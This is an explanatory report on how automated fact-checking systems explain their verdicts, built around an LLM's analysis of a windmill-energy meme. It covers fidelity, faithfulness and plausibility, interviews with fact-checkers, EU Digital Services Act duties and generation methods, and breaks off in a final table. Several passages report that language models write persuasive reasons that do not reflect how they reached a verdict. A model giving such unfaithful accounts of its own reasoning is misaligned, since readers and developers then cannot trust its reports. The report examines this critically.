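# Explanations for automated fact-checking verdicts and the readers they serve

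## What a verdict explanation is and who reads it

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a claim is true. A claim is any statement that someone can check against evidence. A typical system takes a claim, looks for evidence and returns a verdict, such as "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". Many systems also return an explanation, which is anything given with the verdict to show the reason for it. The explanation can be a few highlighted phrases, a chain of logical rules, the system's level of confidence, or several paragraphs of prose, which research papers usually call a justification.

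The practice of explaining verdicts comes from journalism, where fact-checkers have to convince readers of their interpretation of the evidence. Calling a claim false often persuades nobody, as Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2021) point out in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*. Readers need reasons even more when the verdict comes from a model whose workings they cannot inspect.

### From a claim to an explanation

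Guo and colleagues divide automated fact-checking into claim detection, evidence retrieval and claim verification, and split verification into predicting a verdict and producing a justification. Human fact-checkers follow nearly the same order. In *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) describe them as choosing claims, searching for evidence, assigning a verdict and then writing up the check.

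*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on readers that used eight claims. One, which has circulated on social media since 2015, was that a windmill "could spin until it falls apart and never generate as much energy" as went into building it. The researchers gave the claims to a large language model (LLM, the kind of program behind chatbots) and published the inputs and outputs.

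A system that starts from a stream of posts must first pick out the sentence to check. Researchers test whether a claim is check-worthy, meaning that the general public would want to know whether it is true, and checkable, meaning that readily available evidence could settle it ("cubist art is beautiful" is not checkable). The windmill sentence passes both tests. AAP's *Wind turbines produce more energy than it takes to make them* reports over 500 shares for a single copy of the post and lists four organisations that had already debunked the text. Debunked claims recur often enough that CheckThat!, a recurring competition for fact-checking software, puts a search for earlier fact-checks before the search for new evidence in its pipeline (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026, *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*). Such a search is useful for the windmill text. Greenberg's *Actually, wind turbines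 easily produce more power*, a later check for the American site PolitiFact, lists PolitiFact's own 2019 check and an October 2021 check by Reuters among its sources.

In the simplest design, used in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), a retriever then fetches a fixed number of the most relevant documents as evidence, and a verifier predicts a label from the claim and those documents. The windmill evidence came from DRUID, a dataset that Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) built for *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They took real claims from fact-checking sites and collected the fact-checker's own summary for each. Then they searched the web, took the top 20 results from Google and from Bing, split the pages into paragraphs and kept those that a ranking model placed highest. About half of the passages retrieved this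 way had no clear stance on the claim or too little information to settle it.

For the windmill claim the LLM received two passages:

- Evidence 1 comes from PolitiFact's 2019 check. A meme credits the sentence to the Canadian professor Thomas Homer-Dixon, who never said it, and leaves out part of the original text. According to the omitted part, poorly placed windmills may never pay back their energy, while a good site "could generate it in three years or less".
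- Evidence 2 is a single line. It opens with the words "Factually Inaccurate" and continues that analysis of the energy used to produce turbines "does not show that it's greater than the electricity produced" over their working lifetime.

The second passage matches word for word the verdict line of another fact-check, Science Feedback's *Meme image falsely claims wind turbines produce less energy that is used*, so the system had two finished fact-checks of the same meme to work from. A new claim has no finished fact-check. Warren and colleagues, in *Show Me the Work*, count this among the main limits of explanation by summary, which requires an article that a fact-checker has already written.

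The LLM's verdict was False, with a certainty of 31%. That figure reflects how evenly the model spread its probability over the three possible labels. It cannot be the probability of False, since the most likely of three labels always has a probability of at least one third. Many researchers prefer "refuted" to "false" here because the system takes its evidence as given.

Then came the verdict explanation, which makes three points:

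1. The claim comes from a misrepresented quote. "The original quote clarifies" that poorly placed windmills may never pay back their energy but a good site could do so in three years or less, so the claim exaggerates and omits context.
2. Well-sited windmills repay their energy quickly, which makes "the claim that all windmills 'never generate' enough energy" inaccurate.
3. Evidence 2 "confirms that, over time, turbines produce more energy than was invested" in them.

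Some systems now write the whole fact-checking article. CheckThat! added this task in 2026 and gives entrants the claim, verdict and evidence, so their systems only have to write the article.

*Show Me the Work* distinguishes five kinds of explanation. Highlights mark the words in the evidence that most influenced the verdict, perhaps "three years or less". Rules give the logical steps from stored facts to the verdict. Counterfactuals show the smallest change to the input that would alter the verdict, such as adding "in a poor location" to the windmill claim. Similar cases are earlier claims that a person gave the same label. Written summaries condense the evidence into prose that supports the verdict. The popularity of these kinds has changed. Of the ten systems that Kotonya and Toni (2020) compared in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking*, six highlighted text using the model's attention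 weights (numbers that govern how much each word influences the processing of the others), and only two wrote summaries.

Guo and colleagues call simply showing the evidence a rather weak baseline, because readers cannot see from the passages alone how the system reached its verdict.

### Matching the evidence, matching the model, convincing the reader

People who call an explanation good may mean any of three things. Fidelity means that the explanation matches the evidence and the verdict, with nothing invented, overstated or omitted in a way that changes the meaning. Faithfulness means that it matches the process by which the model reached its verdict. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to a reader. Some papers use "faithful" for what this report calls fidelity.

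Fidelity is the easiest to check because it requires only comparing the explanation with the claim and the evidence. The windmill text has three errors, the smallest of which is a misattribution. It puts a paraphrase by PolitiFact's reporter in quotation marks and calls it "the original quote". The paraphrase keeps the meaning, but the actual passage, which the earth scientist David Hughes wrote for a 2009 book, reads "in a poor location, energy payback may be never" (Putterman, 2019, *No, a professor didn't say a windmill will 'never generate' the energy*).

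The second slip is serious because the claim is that a windmill *could* fail to repay its energy, while the explanation refutes the stronger statement that no windmill ever does. Evidence 1 supports the weaker statement for badly placed windmills, and the explanation's first point repeats the line about them without acknowledging that it supports the claim. The verdict is still defensible, since most people who see the sentence on Facebook will take it as a remark about windmills in general, and in that sense it is false. But the explanation should say that it reads the claim this way. A short qualification is enough, as in Full Fact's human-written check *Overblown* (2019), which rates the claim incorrect but concedes that it "could, in theory, be the case for turbines placed in poor locations".

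The explanation also uses "confirms" to present Evidence 2 as a positive finding, but Evidence 2 only denies that turbines consume more energy than they produce and gives no figure for their output. The finding is true. An expert on the Science Feedback page puts the average return at about 20 times the energy invested. A sentence can therefore be true and still lack fidelity, because the evidence given to the system did not establish it. The reverse also happens. "Three years or less" matches Evidence 1 exactly, yet the number goes back to the 2009 book, and Pincelli (2024) estimates a payback time of 0.4 to 0.5 years for a wind farm under construction in New Zealand.

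None of this bears on faithfulness. The windmill explanation opens with "the evidence with the most impact on the AI system's predicted verdict", which is a claim about what happened inside the model. There are two reasons to doubt it. The model was prompted to give its verdict before its reasons, so the written reasons cannot have helped to produce the verdict. Warren and colleagues also lightly edited the texts to make them uniform and ensured that every verdict explanation began with that line. The payback figure may have swayed the model, but it may equally have reacted to the "No" at the start of Evidence 1, to the words "Factually Inaccurate", or to traces in its training data of a meme that fact-checkers had debunked many times. Hagström and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained to verify claims ignored their evidence altogether. Deleting the sentence about payback and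 rerunning the system to see whether the verdict changes might settle the matter, but reading the explanation more closely will not.

Having the model write its reasons before the verdict might help somewhat, but Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reviews evidence that even step-by-step reasoning can rationalise an answer that other factors produced.

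Other designs rule out faithful explanations, or at least give no reason to expect them. In *TRACE* (2025), a system that rates the reliability of statements on the web, one model assigns a score and a separate model writes bullet points to justify it. The developers changed the score the second model received, for example from 0.3 to 0.8, and measured whether its reasons changed to match. A model that passes this test produces reasons that fit the score, but it would do so for any score, and it has no access to how the first model arrived at one. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes an entry to the article-writing competition in which an LLM receives the human fact-checker's verdict and writes an article to support it. This is a sensible way to draft an article, but the article can't report a model's reasoning for the verdict because a human reached it.

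The windmill text is strongest on plausibility. It numbers its points, quotes its sources and ends with a firm statement. If an editor corrected all three slips, the text would have fidelity, but we would know no more than before about how it relates to the model's process. If experiments showed that the word "No" decided the verdict, a one-line explanation reporting this would be perfectly faithful, but hardly anyone would accept it as a reason to disbelieve the claim. Sun warns about the more common combination, persuasive text that does not reflect the model's decision process, because it gives people unfounded confidence.

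An explanation also has to do more than convince. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes to measure whether a justification lets a reader tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. A justification that is equally persuasive in both cases fails that test, however well written it is.

### The readers and what they have to decide

Researchers rarely specify whom their explanations are for. In *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023) reviewed 100 highly cited papers and recorded the intended users. Among the accounts of intended use that involved producing justifications, only 6.25% mentioned a user, and that user was always a professional journalist. Yet researchers test explanations almost exclusively on laypeople from a handful of Western countries, according to *Show Me the Work*.

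Professional fact-checkers, who publish checks of other people's statements under their own names, have to decide whether to rely on the system's verdict, do more research or drop the claim. If one of them copied "the original quote" from the windmill explanation into an article about the misquotation, the article would itself contain a misquotation. Journalists who check their own newsroom's copy only have to decide before publication whether a sentence can stand.

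Members of the public decide whether to believe the claim and whether to share it. The misattributed quote does them little harm. The change from "could" to "never" may do more, since anyone who knows of a badly sited turbine has a reason to dismiss the whole check.

Content moderators decide whether to leave a post alone, label it, show it to fewer people or remove it. PolitiFact's windmill check began with moderation, when Facebook's programme against false news flagged the meme. In half of the accounts of automated moderation that Schlichtkrull and colleagues found, no moderator would read an explanation, because software would remove whatever it classified as false.

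The person who posted the meme has a stake in the verdict and must decide whether to accept it, correct the post or contest the decision. In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires hosting services to give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove or demote content as illegal or contrary to their terms. The restrictions it lists do not include a label that leaves the post as visible as before. A poster who contests the verdict will probably first dispute the word "could".

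Developers, finally, have to decide whether to repair the search, the verdict model or the component that writes the text, so they need a faithful explanation more than a polished one. If the verdict model called the windmill claim false because of the word "No", that model is at fault, and a fluent paragraph about payback times would lead developers to look for the problem elsewhere.

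## What fact-checkers and other readers need from an explanation

In 2020, the researchers Kotonya and Toni compared ten explainable fact-checking systems using an early list of eight properties that an explanation should have. They took seven from Sokol and Flach's 2019 list of general requirements for machine-learning explanations and the eighth, impartiality, from the journalism literature on fact-checking. A system got a mark for each property its designers had considered, regardless of how well they had achieved it.

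| Property | What the explanation should do | Systems that considered it (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable | Offer a next step, such as a corrected version of the claim or credible sources against it | 0 |
| Causal | Come from a full causal model linking the inputs to the verdict | 0 |
| Coherent | Agree with what the reader already knows, and at the very least with the laws of nature | 3 |
| Context-full | Appear with enough context for the reader to understand it | 10 |
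| Interactive | Let the reader send feedback to the system | 2 |
| Impartial | Stay free of bias from the evidence, such as partisan language or opinion presented as fact | 2 |
| Parsimonious | Give the necessary information with little redundant text | 7 |
| Chronological | Take account of when someone made the claim and what people knew then | 0 |

Some of these marks were easy to earn. Every system counted as context-full because it presented its explanation alongside the claim. The rule for coherence was debatable. Kotonya and Toni withheld that mark from methods based on attention or generated text because such methods are non-deterministic, yet they gave it to their own text summariser, for which they had defined three measures of coherence. The properties for which no system earned a mark are more worrying. Readers could not learn from the windmill explanation that its payback figure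 came from a 2009 book, whereas a system built with chronology in mind would have dated the figure.

In *Show Me the Work*, Warren and colleagues object that these properties reflect what developers assume makes an explanation satisfactory, not the needs of the people who would use one. Any given property may still be right, but the list alone can't show whether something is missing or which property should take priority when two conflict. To find out, Warren and colleagues interviewed ten fact-checking professionals.

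### What ten fact-checkers asked for

The researchers advertised on mailing lists for fact-checkers and investigative journalists, on social media, and at an international fact-checking conference in June 2024. They received 31 genuine replies, after discarding more than 200 spurious ones, and interviewed ten people. Three participants worked in Poland, one each in Ukraine, Argentina, the United States, Zimbabwe, Nigeria and India, and one in both Ireland and the United States. They had two to twelve years of experience. Eight worked for fact-checking organisations, and two were freelance investigative journalists who had previously done so. In video interviews of about an hour, participants described how they had handled a recent claim, which tools they used at each step, and how they thought those tools worked.

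The lead author coded the transcripts line by line and grouped the codes into themes, which the whole team then discussed. The themes came from the transcripts, not from a preset list, and they changed as the work went on. For example, several participants ran the same image through more than one detection tool when the confidence scores disagreed. The team first grouped this under the use of multiple tools, but later interviews showed so much demand for explanations of the scores that uncertainty became a separate theme. After eight interviews no new themes appeared, and two more interviews confirmed the existing ones.

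How much explanation participants wanted depended on the stage of the work. Six used AI tools to find claims, for instance by monitoring social media or live debates, and most of them did not much care how the tools worked, since a bad suggestion does little harm. Some formed their own theories. A Nigerian journalist who had watched a live-debate tool from the British charity Full Fact concluded that it picks out superlatives and sentences containing figures. Warren and colleagues think a short explanation of why a tool selected a claim could still be useful, mainly for exposing bias in the selection.

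Evidence retrieval matters more, and participants described it as the core of the job. Above all, they wanted primary sources, such as court documents, official statistics, original footage, or the person who made the statement. The Ukrainian journalist avoided news articles because "media will provide interpretation". Participants wanted to know which terms an automated search had used, which sources it had checked, why it had rated a document as relevant, and how credible the source was. They would still open each document themselves. They also needed to know what the search had failed to find. When public records are not enough, a fact-checker contacts an official or an academic, and can't tell what to ask them from "not enough evidence" alone.

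Most automated systems draw on Wikipedia, news articles or existing fact-checks, so they are poorly suited to meeting the demand for primary sources. The participants would probably have treated the two windmill passages as leads, then consulted the 2009 book and measurements of turbines' energy use.

The fact-checkers wanted to see how specific pieces of evidence led to the verdict. A Polish fact-checker who used tools for detecting manipulated video asked for timestamps and screenshots, partly to save time and partly to show her readers the flaw. Percentages were less welcome. The director of a Polish organisation asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another Polish participant said that a bare figure of 70% would make him more sceptical, but that he would value a reason, such as the tool's reliance on a report by a scientist with a record of retractions. However, an Indian fact-checker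 who had been about half sure that an item was AI-generated said the tool's confidence made him more confident too. That added confidence is justified only if the score is reliable, and Warren and colleagues cite evidence that LLMs tend to overestimate their own confidence. At the time, they described explanations of where a model's uncertainty comes from as unexplored, but researchers have since begun to study them.

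Nine participants wanted to know how a tool did its task, explained in terms of their own work. An American journalist who trains others recalled a claim-detection tool that came with a link to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning. She credited the developers for their openness but had no idea what the paper meant. It would have helped her more to read that the tool had searched a person's tweets from the past twelve months and filtered them by certain keywords.

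Seven also asked about the tool's origins, especially the sources, amount and languages of its training data. This mattered in practice to those who worked in languages other than English or outside the West. The Nigerian journalist found that transcription tools could not handle his accent, and others found tools less reliable on text and video in their own languages. These complaints date from mid-2024, and newer models may have fixed some of the problems, but fact-checkers still need to know where a tool is likely to be weak. Unlike the other requests, this one concerns the tool as a whole, so a developer could answer it once in the documentation.

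Replicability was the most prominent theme in how participants explained their own checks. Warren and colleagues count nine participants under this theme in their table and all ten in their text. Replicability means giving enough detail for a reader to repeat the check: which website to open, which database to search and with what terms, which page to turn to, and why the fact-checker trusted that source. Some participants avoided paid tools so that readers could repeat the check for free. The windmill explanation doesn't meet this standard because it starts from two passages without describing the searches and ranking that produced them.

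Six participants said that what they tell readers also depends on the verdict. For a false claim, they first explain how they know it is false and where the error came from, such as a misquotation or cherry-picked data, and then say what is true. Half-true claims take longer because fact-checkers have to supply the missing context. When a claim is unverifiable, some participants have had to give up for lack of information. Others publish everything they have found and let readers judge because, as one put it, "the lack of information is also information". Automated systems tend to produce the same type of explanation whatever the verdict. The windmill text might have been better if its template had allowed for a claim that is wrong in general but right about badly sited turbines.

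Warren and colleagues see limited support in the interviews for five of the eight properties: coherence, causality, context, impartiality and, in part, parsimony. The agreement is looser than it looks because the same word can mean different things. A causal explanation in Kotonya and Toni's sense requires a causal model, whereas the fact-checkers wanted an argument whose steps follow from one another. The fact-checkers also made three demands that none of the eight properties covers: readers should be able to replicate the check, verify each part of it, and see what is uncertain or missing.

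Ten people are a small sample of a profession that had 439 independent projects in 111 countries in May 2024. All the interviews were in English, and they took place during several major election campaigns, when many fact-checkers had no time to spare. People who volunteer for a study of AI tools may also care more about such tools than their colleagues do. Small samples are common in interview research. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of how people judge the accuracy of chatbots, is based on interviews with eight Americans. Such samples are suitable for finding out what kinds of need exist, but they can't establish how common each need is, so "nine out of ten" here doesn't mean 90% of fact-checkers. The participants were also describing what they would like, and it would take experiments with journalists to find out whether explanations built to their wishes would improve their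 verdicts.

### Whom research papers have in mind

The shortage of interviews would matter less if developers had been working closely with particular readers, but the review by Schlichtkrull and colleagues suggests that mostly they had not. Two of them read the introductions of 100 highly cited papers, and the abstracts where necessary, and noted who was supposed to use the system, how, and for what purpose. Their labels agreed well (0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Many papers contained more than one account of intended use, so the percentages below overlap.

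In 56% of the papers, at least one account of how the work would be used was vague. The most common problem, found in 31%, was proposing to identify misinformation without saying what should happen to it afterwards. In 19%, the work was presented as a way to fight misinformation without any use being given for it, and 14% proposed to debunk claims without making clear whether the system would help human fact-checkers or replace them.

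Full automation was the most common of the clear accounts, at 22% of papers, followed by help for journalists who check public claims, at 18%. Only 8% of papers offered help to people reading the news or social media, 4% offered it to newsrooms checking their own copy, and another 4% proposed automated content moderation.

Even among the clear accounts, only 51% named a user, and the vague ones hardly ever did. The users named were usually professional journalists (62%). None of the 100 papers listed human moderators as intended users. The results were worse still for systems that produce justifications (the 6.25% already mentioned).

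Papers that name journalists as intended users can also fail to serve them. Of the papers that aimed to replace fact-checkers, 81% relied on classification, which yields a label, and only 31% included a search for evidence, which the interviewees considered the core of their work. Several papers proposed giving fact-checkers a truth score, although fact-checkers had already said they strongly doubted that such scores were useful.

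*Social Good or Scientific Curiosity?* (Chamoun, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) applied the same scheme to 102 papers from 2023 and 2024 and found signs of change. The share proposing full automation fell from 22.0% to 7.8%, while the share proposing to assist human fact-checkers rose from 18.0% to 27.5%. The share aiming to generate justifications rose from 9.0% to 21.6%. But an LLM-based system assigned these labels, and on a test set its labels overlapped with those of human annotators by only about 35%. The samples also differ, since the earlier one consisted of highly cited papers. The drop in full automation is big enough that the direction is probably right, but the exact figures are not reliable. Vague proposals for debunking also became more common, so researchers are more interested in explanations but still lack a clear idea of who should read them.

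### The public, developers and moderators

Warren and colleagues name laypeople, developers and content moderators as groups with their own needs, but did not interview any of them. The discussion below therefore relies more on argument than on what members of these groups have said.

For the public, the origin of the evidence may matter as much as its content. Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn that people who see a long list of documents may judge a claim by how many there are, even when most come from a single source. The two windmill passages look independent, but both check the same meme, and a lay reader would need to know that before counting them as two pieces of evidence.

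In 2020, Kotonya and Toni observed that every system in their survey explained individual verdicts, but none explained how an earlier decision, such as the choice of evidence, had affected a later one. This gave developers little help in finding the step that failed. Developers can, however, use material that would be useless to most other people. Kotonya and Toni distinguish interpretability, which lets someone with the right expertise analyse a model's decision-making, from explainability, which means that the model supplies a rationale. A table of attention weights might make a model more interpretable without providing a rationale.

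There is less information about what moderators need, although *Transparency as Architecture* (2026), a study of the EU's AI Act, lists them with journalists as users of fact-checking systems whose output can determine what happens to a post. Some of their needs follow from the task. A moderator applies a platform's rules, and whether a claim is false is only part of that. If the person who posted the windmill sentence was quoting it to mock it, even a perfect explanation of why the claim is false would point to the wrong action. Moderators also have to work quickly, and they may have to give reasons to the person whose post they restrict.

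### The right to reasons for restricted posts

In the European Union those reasons are a legal duty. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, in the text that the Council of the European Union published, covers all hosting services, including social media platforms. It applies when a service does any of the following because it considers content illegal or contrary to its terms:

- restricts the visibility of a post, which includes removing it, disabling access to it and demoting it;
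- suspends, ends or otherwise restricts payments;
- suspends or ends the service, in whole or in part;
- suspends or closes the user's account.

The user must receive a statement of reasons by the day the restriction begins. The statement must identify the restriction and, where relevant, its duration and the territory it covers. It must give the facts behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether the service acted on someone else's report. It must disclose any use of automation to find the content or decide what to do about it. It must cite the law or contract term and include the reasons the content breaches it. It must also include how the user can contest the decision through the platform's own complaints system, an out-of-court body or the courts.

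The duty does not apply if the service has no contact details for the user, if the content is deceptive high-volume commercial material, or if the service is carrying out an official order under Article 9, which has its own rules on giving reasons.

A false statement about windmills will rarely be illegal, so a platform that demotes it would normally rely on its own terms. Article 17 does not expressly require the platform to publish the evidence against a claim, but if the terms forbid false claims, the platform probably could not explain the breach without giving some reason for thinking the claim false. The duty to disclose automation is weaker. The platform must give information on its use of automated means, but it does not have to describe how a model moved from the evidence to its verdict, so an explanation could meet the legal minimum without being at all faithful to the model's reasoning.

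The Act sets a test of usefulness that most research papers lack: the information must be specific enough for the user to exercise the available remedies. Someone who wrote that a windmill "could" fail to generate as much energy as it took to build, and who receives a refutation of the claim that it "never" does, knows what to complain about but has not received an answer to what they wrote. Under Article 20, online platforms other than small ones must accept such complaints free of charge for at least six months, and qualified staff must supervise the outcome. The person handling the complaint therefore also reads the reasons and has to decide whether they are sound.

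It is less certain whether a fact-check label alone triggers Article 17. On an ordinary reading it does not, since labels are not among the restrictions listed above. The duty plainly applies if the platform also blurs the post or shows it to fewer people. But the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical guide to its public database of statements of reasons, includes "Labelled content" among the visibility restrictions that platforms can report, next to removal and demotion. The Commission's *General FAQ* refers readers to the database's documentation for how its fields correspond to Article 17. The ordinary reading still fits the words of the Act better, and an option in a reporting form does not change the law. A cautious platform might send reasons for a label anyway, and a user whose post is labelled "false" has much the same interest in knowing why as one whose post is restricted.

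Notice is more urgent for demotion than for labelling or removal. Leerssen points out in *An end to shadow banning?* that people can see for themselves when a platform removes a post or suspends an account, but may be unable to detect that it has demoted or delisted something. An explanation of a demotion or delisting must first tell them that the platform made a decision.

### Where the needs conflict

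The sharpest conflict is between traceability and brevity. An explanation that lists every search, every source and the reason for choosing each source will be long, and Kotonya and Toni count redundant text as a fault. Warren and colleagues conclude that designers should not save space by cutting details a fact-checker needs. One of the Polish fact-checkers described a compromise that his organisation already uses. Each article opens with a short list of arguments ending in the verdict, followed by the full explanation. If the arguments don't lead to the verdict, the team keeps working on the article.

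Software could easily copy this arrangement, with a summary on top and the search record a click away. This would make the explanation shorter to read, but someone would still have to decide what belongs in the summary, and participants knew that some readers remember only the word "true" or "false". For the windmill claim, the summary would have to include the concession about poor locations, because some readers may never open the rest.

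One-word verdicts are quick to understand, but one participant complained that they make reality much simpler than it is. A verdict written as a sentence can specify which part of a claim is wrong. The same participant noted, however, that sentences need verbs and some verbs carry emotion, so the more accurate verdict may be less impartial.

An explanation can also be easy to understand without being faithful to how the tool works, and the fact-checkers were divided over which quality they preferred. Three wanted explanations that they could follow and pass on to readers, even if the tool did not really work that way. The American trainer was uneasy about this and wondered whether such a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". Her worry applies less to the search, because software can log its queries and the pages it opens, and that record can be both accurate and readable. It applies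 more to the step from evidence to verdict, where an LLM leaves no comparable log and a tidy, human-looking argument may be an invention.

The fact-checkers who took part admitted that their research can be chaotic and that their published articles also leave out many of the steps. They consider a fact-check replicable if a reader can follow a clear route to the same conclusion, even if it doesn't record everything they did. A developer trying to repair a system would want to see the dead ends too.

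The law has a similar conflict. Article 17 requires information that is easy to comprehend and also "as precise and specific as reasonably possible". Online platforms must also send their statements to the European Commission's database, where the explanation of a breach is limited to 2,000 characters and may not contain personal data. Platforms would have to remove evidence that names private individuals from that copy, even where a fact-checker would want it for replication. Under the Act, platforms may also have to disclose to the user the identity of whoever reported a post, but only where strictly necessary.

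All ten fact-checkers told the researchers they cannot predict what their readers already know, so they assume very little and explain a great deal. The detail may help a reader new to the subject or a colleague who wants to repeat the check, but a moderator with a queue of posts to review does not need most of it.

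## How explanations are written from evidence

Methods for writing explanations differ mainly in what they start from. The earliest methods copied sentences from an article that a fact-checker had already published. Later ones paraphrased such articles, and current systems search for evidence and write from what they find. Methods that depend less on the human article can handle more claims, but they can also get more wrong.

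### Copying sentences from a finished article

*Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) was the first study of how to generate explanations for verdicts. It used PolitiFact articles, which end with a short summary of the reasons for the verdict. The body of an article averages 904 words and the summary 89. The researchers removed the summary and trained a model to reconstruct it from sentences in the body. They used the LIAR-PLUS dataset, with 10,146 claims for training, 1,278 for tuning and 1,255 for testing.

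Training such a model requires labels showing which sentences are the right ones, and nobody had marked them. The researchers therefore used software to pick out the four sentences in each article that shared the most two-word sequences with the summary, and labeled these 1 and all others 0. The model, built on a small language model called DistilBERT, takes the claim and the article as input and gives every sentence a score between 0 and 1. The four highest-scoring sentences become the explanation.

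A companion model read the same text and predicted one of PolitiFact's six verdicts, from "true" down to "pants on fire". The researchers then trained a joint model for both tasks, whose two halves share part of their internal representations. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two errors:

*L* = γ · *H*(*p*ₑ, *y*ₑ) + η · *H*(*p*ᵥ, *y*ᵥ)

Here *p*ₑ are the sentence scores and *y*ₑ the 0-or-1 labels, while *p*ᵥ are the probabilities the model gives the six verdicts and *y*ᵥ is PolitiFact's verdict. *H* is the cross-entropy, which shrinks as the model puts more probability on the right answer. The best weights were γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1. They brought two errors of different sizes to roughly the same scale, so the explanation didn't necessarily matter nine times as much as the verdict.

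Joint training improved the verdicts slightly, raising the F1 score averaged over the six verdicts from 0.313 to 0.323 (1 is perfect). A model given PolitiFact's own summary instead of the article reached 0.443, so the verdict is much easier to recover from the summaries than from the full articles.

The results for the explanations conflict. The joint model's explanations had slightly less word overlap with PolitiFact's summaries than the other model's, scoring 35.1 against 35.7 out of 100. But three annotators who ranked explanations for 40 claims preferred the joint model's, with an average rank of 1.90 against 2.03 (PolitiFact's summaries got 1.58). Agreement among the annotators was poor, so this is weak support for the joint model. Pairs of annotators also judged whether a claim was true or false from the explanation alone. Both were right for 30% of the joint model's explanations,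 24% of the other model's and only 40% of PolitiFact's summaries.

A model that copies sentences cannot invent a figure, but it typically fails by taking them out of context. One explanation for the claim that a member of Congress was the most absent in Wisconsin's delegation ends with the question of whether she really was. The answer appears later in the article, but the model did not select it. A model could just as easily copy the line about windmills repaying their energy in three years and leave out the one about poor locations.

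The decisive weakness of extraction is that it needs a fact-checking article as input. As *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* points out, that article exists only after someone has checked the claim, and by then PolitiFact has written a better summary. Extraction can shorten archived checks of recurring claims, such as the windmill meme, but a new claim has no article to copy from.

### Rewriting the article in new words

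An abstractive summariser writes its own sentences. For *Learning to Generate and Evaluate Fact-Checking Explanations with Transformers* (2024), Feher, Khered and colleagues collected 14,121 claims with fact-checks from the BBC, Full Fact and FactCheck.org and used them to train T5, a general text-to-text model. The input was the claim followed by the article. The target was the journalists' short verdict and explanation, or just the headline for FactCheck.org, which supplied nothing longer. Training raised the probability of each target word given the words before it, so the model generates the verdict and reasons as one string of text.

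The generated explanations read well but have new kinds of flaws. For the claim that Britain was testing 330,000 people a day for Covid-19, the model generated the explanation that this was not true, because 366,397 people "were newly tested in the week" ending on 22 July. The figure and the verdict are both right, but the explanation leaves out the division by seven, which gives about 52,000 people a day. A hasty reader will see a number that seems to confirm the claim.

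For claims checked by Full Fact, Feher and colleagues also tried replacing the article with the snippets that Google displays under its top ten results, excluding the fact-check itself. Word overlap with the journalists' explanations fell from 35.5 to 25.2, and adding passages from the linked pages hardly changed that. Without the article, the model produced sentences such as "This is based on military spending, not military spending". It declared a claim about lockdowns untrue and then repeated it word for word. For some claims, the verdict changed from "False" to "True" when the researchers fed in the snippets differently. The model also contradicted itself when it had the full article. In one explanation, it wrote that an antibiotic "isn't in any UK vaccines" and continued, "It's in many vaccines".

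JustiLM (Zeng and Gao, 2024) generates explanations from retrieved documents. It uses human-written fact-checking articles only as an extra signal during training, so it can try to explain a verdict on a claim that nobody has checked yet.

### Searching first and writing afterwards

LLMs removed most of the need for special training, because a developer can now prompt a general model to search for evidence, judge it and write up the result. AVeriTeC, a recurring competition for systems that check real-world claims against web evidence, gives an idea of how well systems search and judge. According to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025), a system collects documents, may turn them into questions and answers, and predicts a verdict. The verdict counts as correct only if the system's evidence also covers enough of the facts in the reference evidence.

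*AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) describes the winning system of 2025, which scored 0.33 on 1,000 unseen claims, while the runner-up scored 0.27. The winner therefore combined a correct verdict with adequate evidence for only a third of the claims. The organisers wanted efficient systems, and the winner needed 54 seconds per claim, so a slower system that uses more computation might do better. The score does not measure the wording of the explanation, but an explanation can hardly be better than the evidence behind it.

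### Breaking the claim into questions

Many claims are too tangled for a single search. Fact-checkers split them into questions they can look up, and Altoe, Pinto and Pinto (2025), in *Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild*, built a system for journalists around the same habit. It works in eight steps and lets the journalist inspect the result of each:

1. An LLM writes ten yes-or-no questions with a reason for each. For five of them the prompt tells it to assume that the claim is true, and for the other five that it is false.
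2. A program searches the web for each question and keeps the text of the top ten pages. It skips fact-checking sites and unreliable sites, as well as anything published after the claim.
3. Another program condenses each page to the parts closest in meaning to the question.
4. An LLM merges the ten condensed pages into one explanation per question, with instructions to use only that text.
5. An LLM answers each question with "yes", "no" or "unverified".
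6. A small classifier turns the answers into one of six verdicts.
7. An LLM writes a full article from the questions, the explanations and the verdict.
8. A program shortens the article to a summary.

The classifier in step 6 receives only six counts, not the text of the evidence. Three are the numbers of "yes", "no" and "unverified" answers to the questions that assume the claim is true, and the other three are the same counts for the other set of questions. Altoe and colleagues trained the classifier on only 539 claims, and training on more did not improve it much.

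On a test set of political claims, the system reached a "soft accuracy" of 0.80, against 0.68 for the best earlier system that started from the claim alone. Soft accuracy also counts a verdict as correct if it is one step off, such as "mostly true" for "true". This is reasonable, since fact-checking organisations often disagree by a step, but it makes the task much easier. A program that always answered "half true" would score 0.61 on the system's training data. On a mixture of claims from three fact-checking organisations, the best version reached 0.70 after the researchers removed claims about images and claims that nobody could verify.

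### The windmill claim in ten questions

Take a copy of the windmill post from 2026. The system would skip PolitiFact and Science Feedback, the only two sources behind the explanation discussed earlier. Suppose it finds two others instead: the 2009 book from which the meme took its text, and Pincelli's 2024 study of a wind farm in New Zealand. Ten questions of the right kind, written and answered by hand, might look like this:

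| Assumption | Question | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Could a turbine in a poor location never repay the energy used to build it? | Yes | 2009 book |
| True | Does a turbine at a good site take more than ten years to repay its energy? | No | 2009 book |
| True | Does a modern wind farm take more than ten years to repay its energy? | No | Pincelli |
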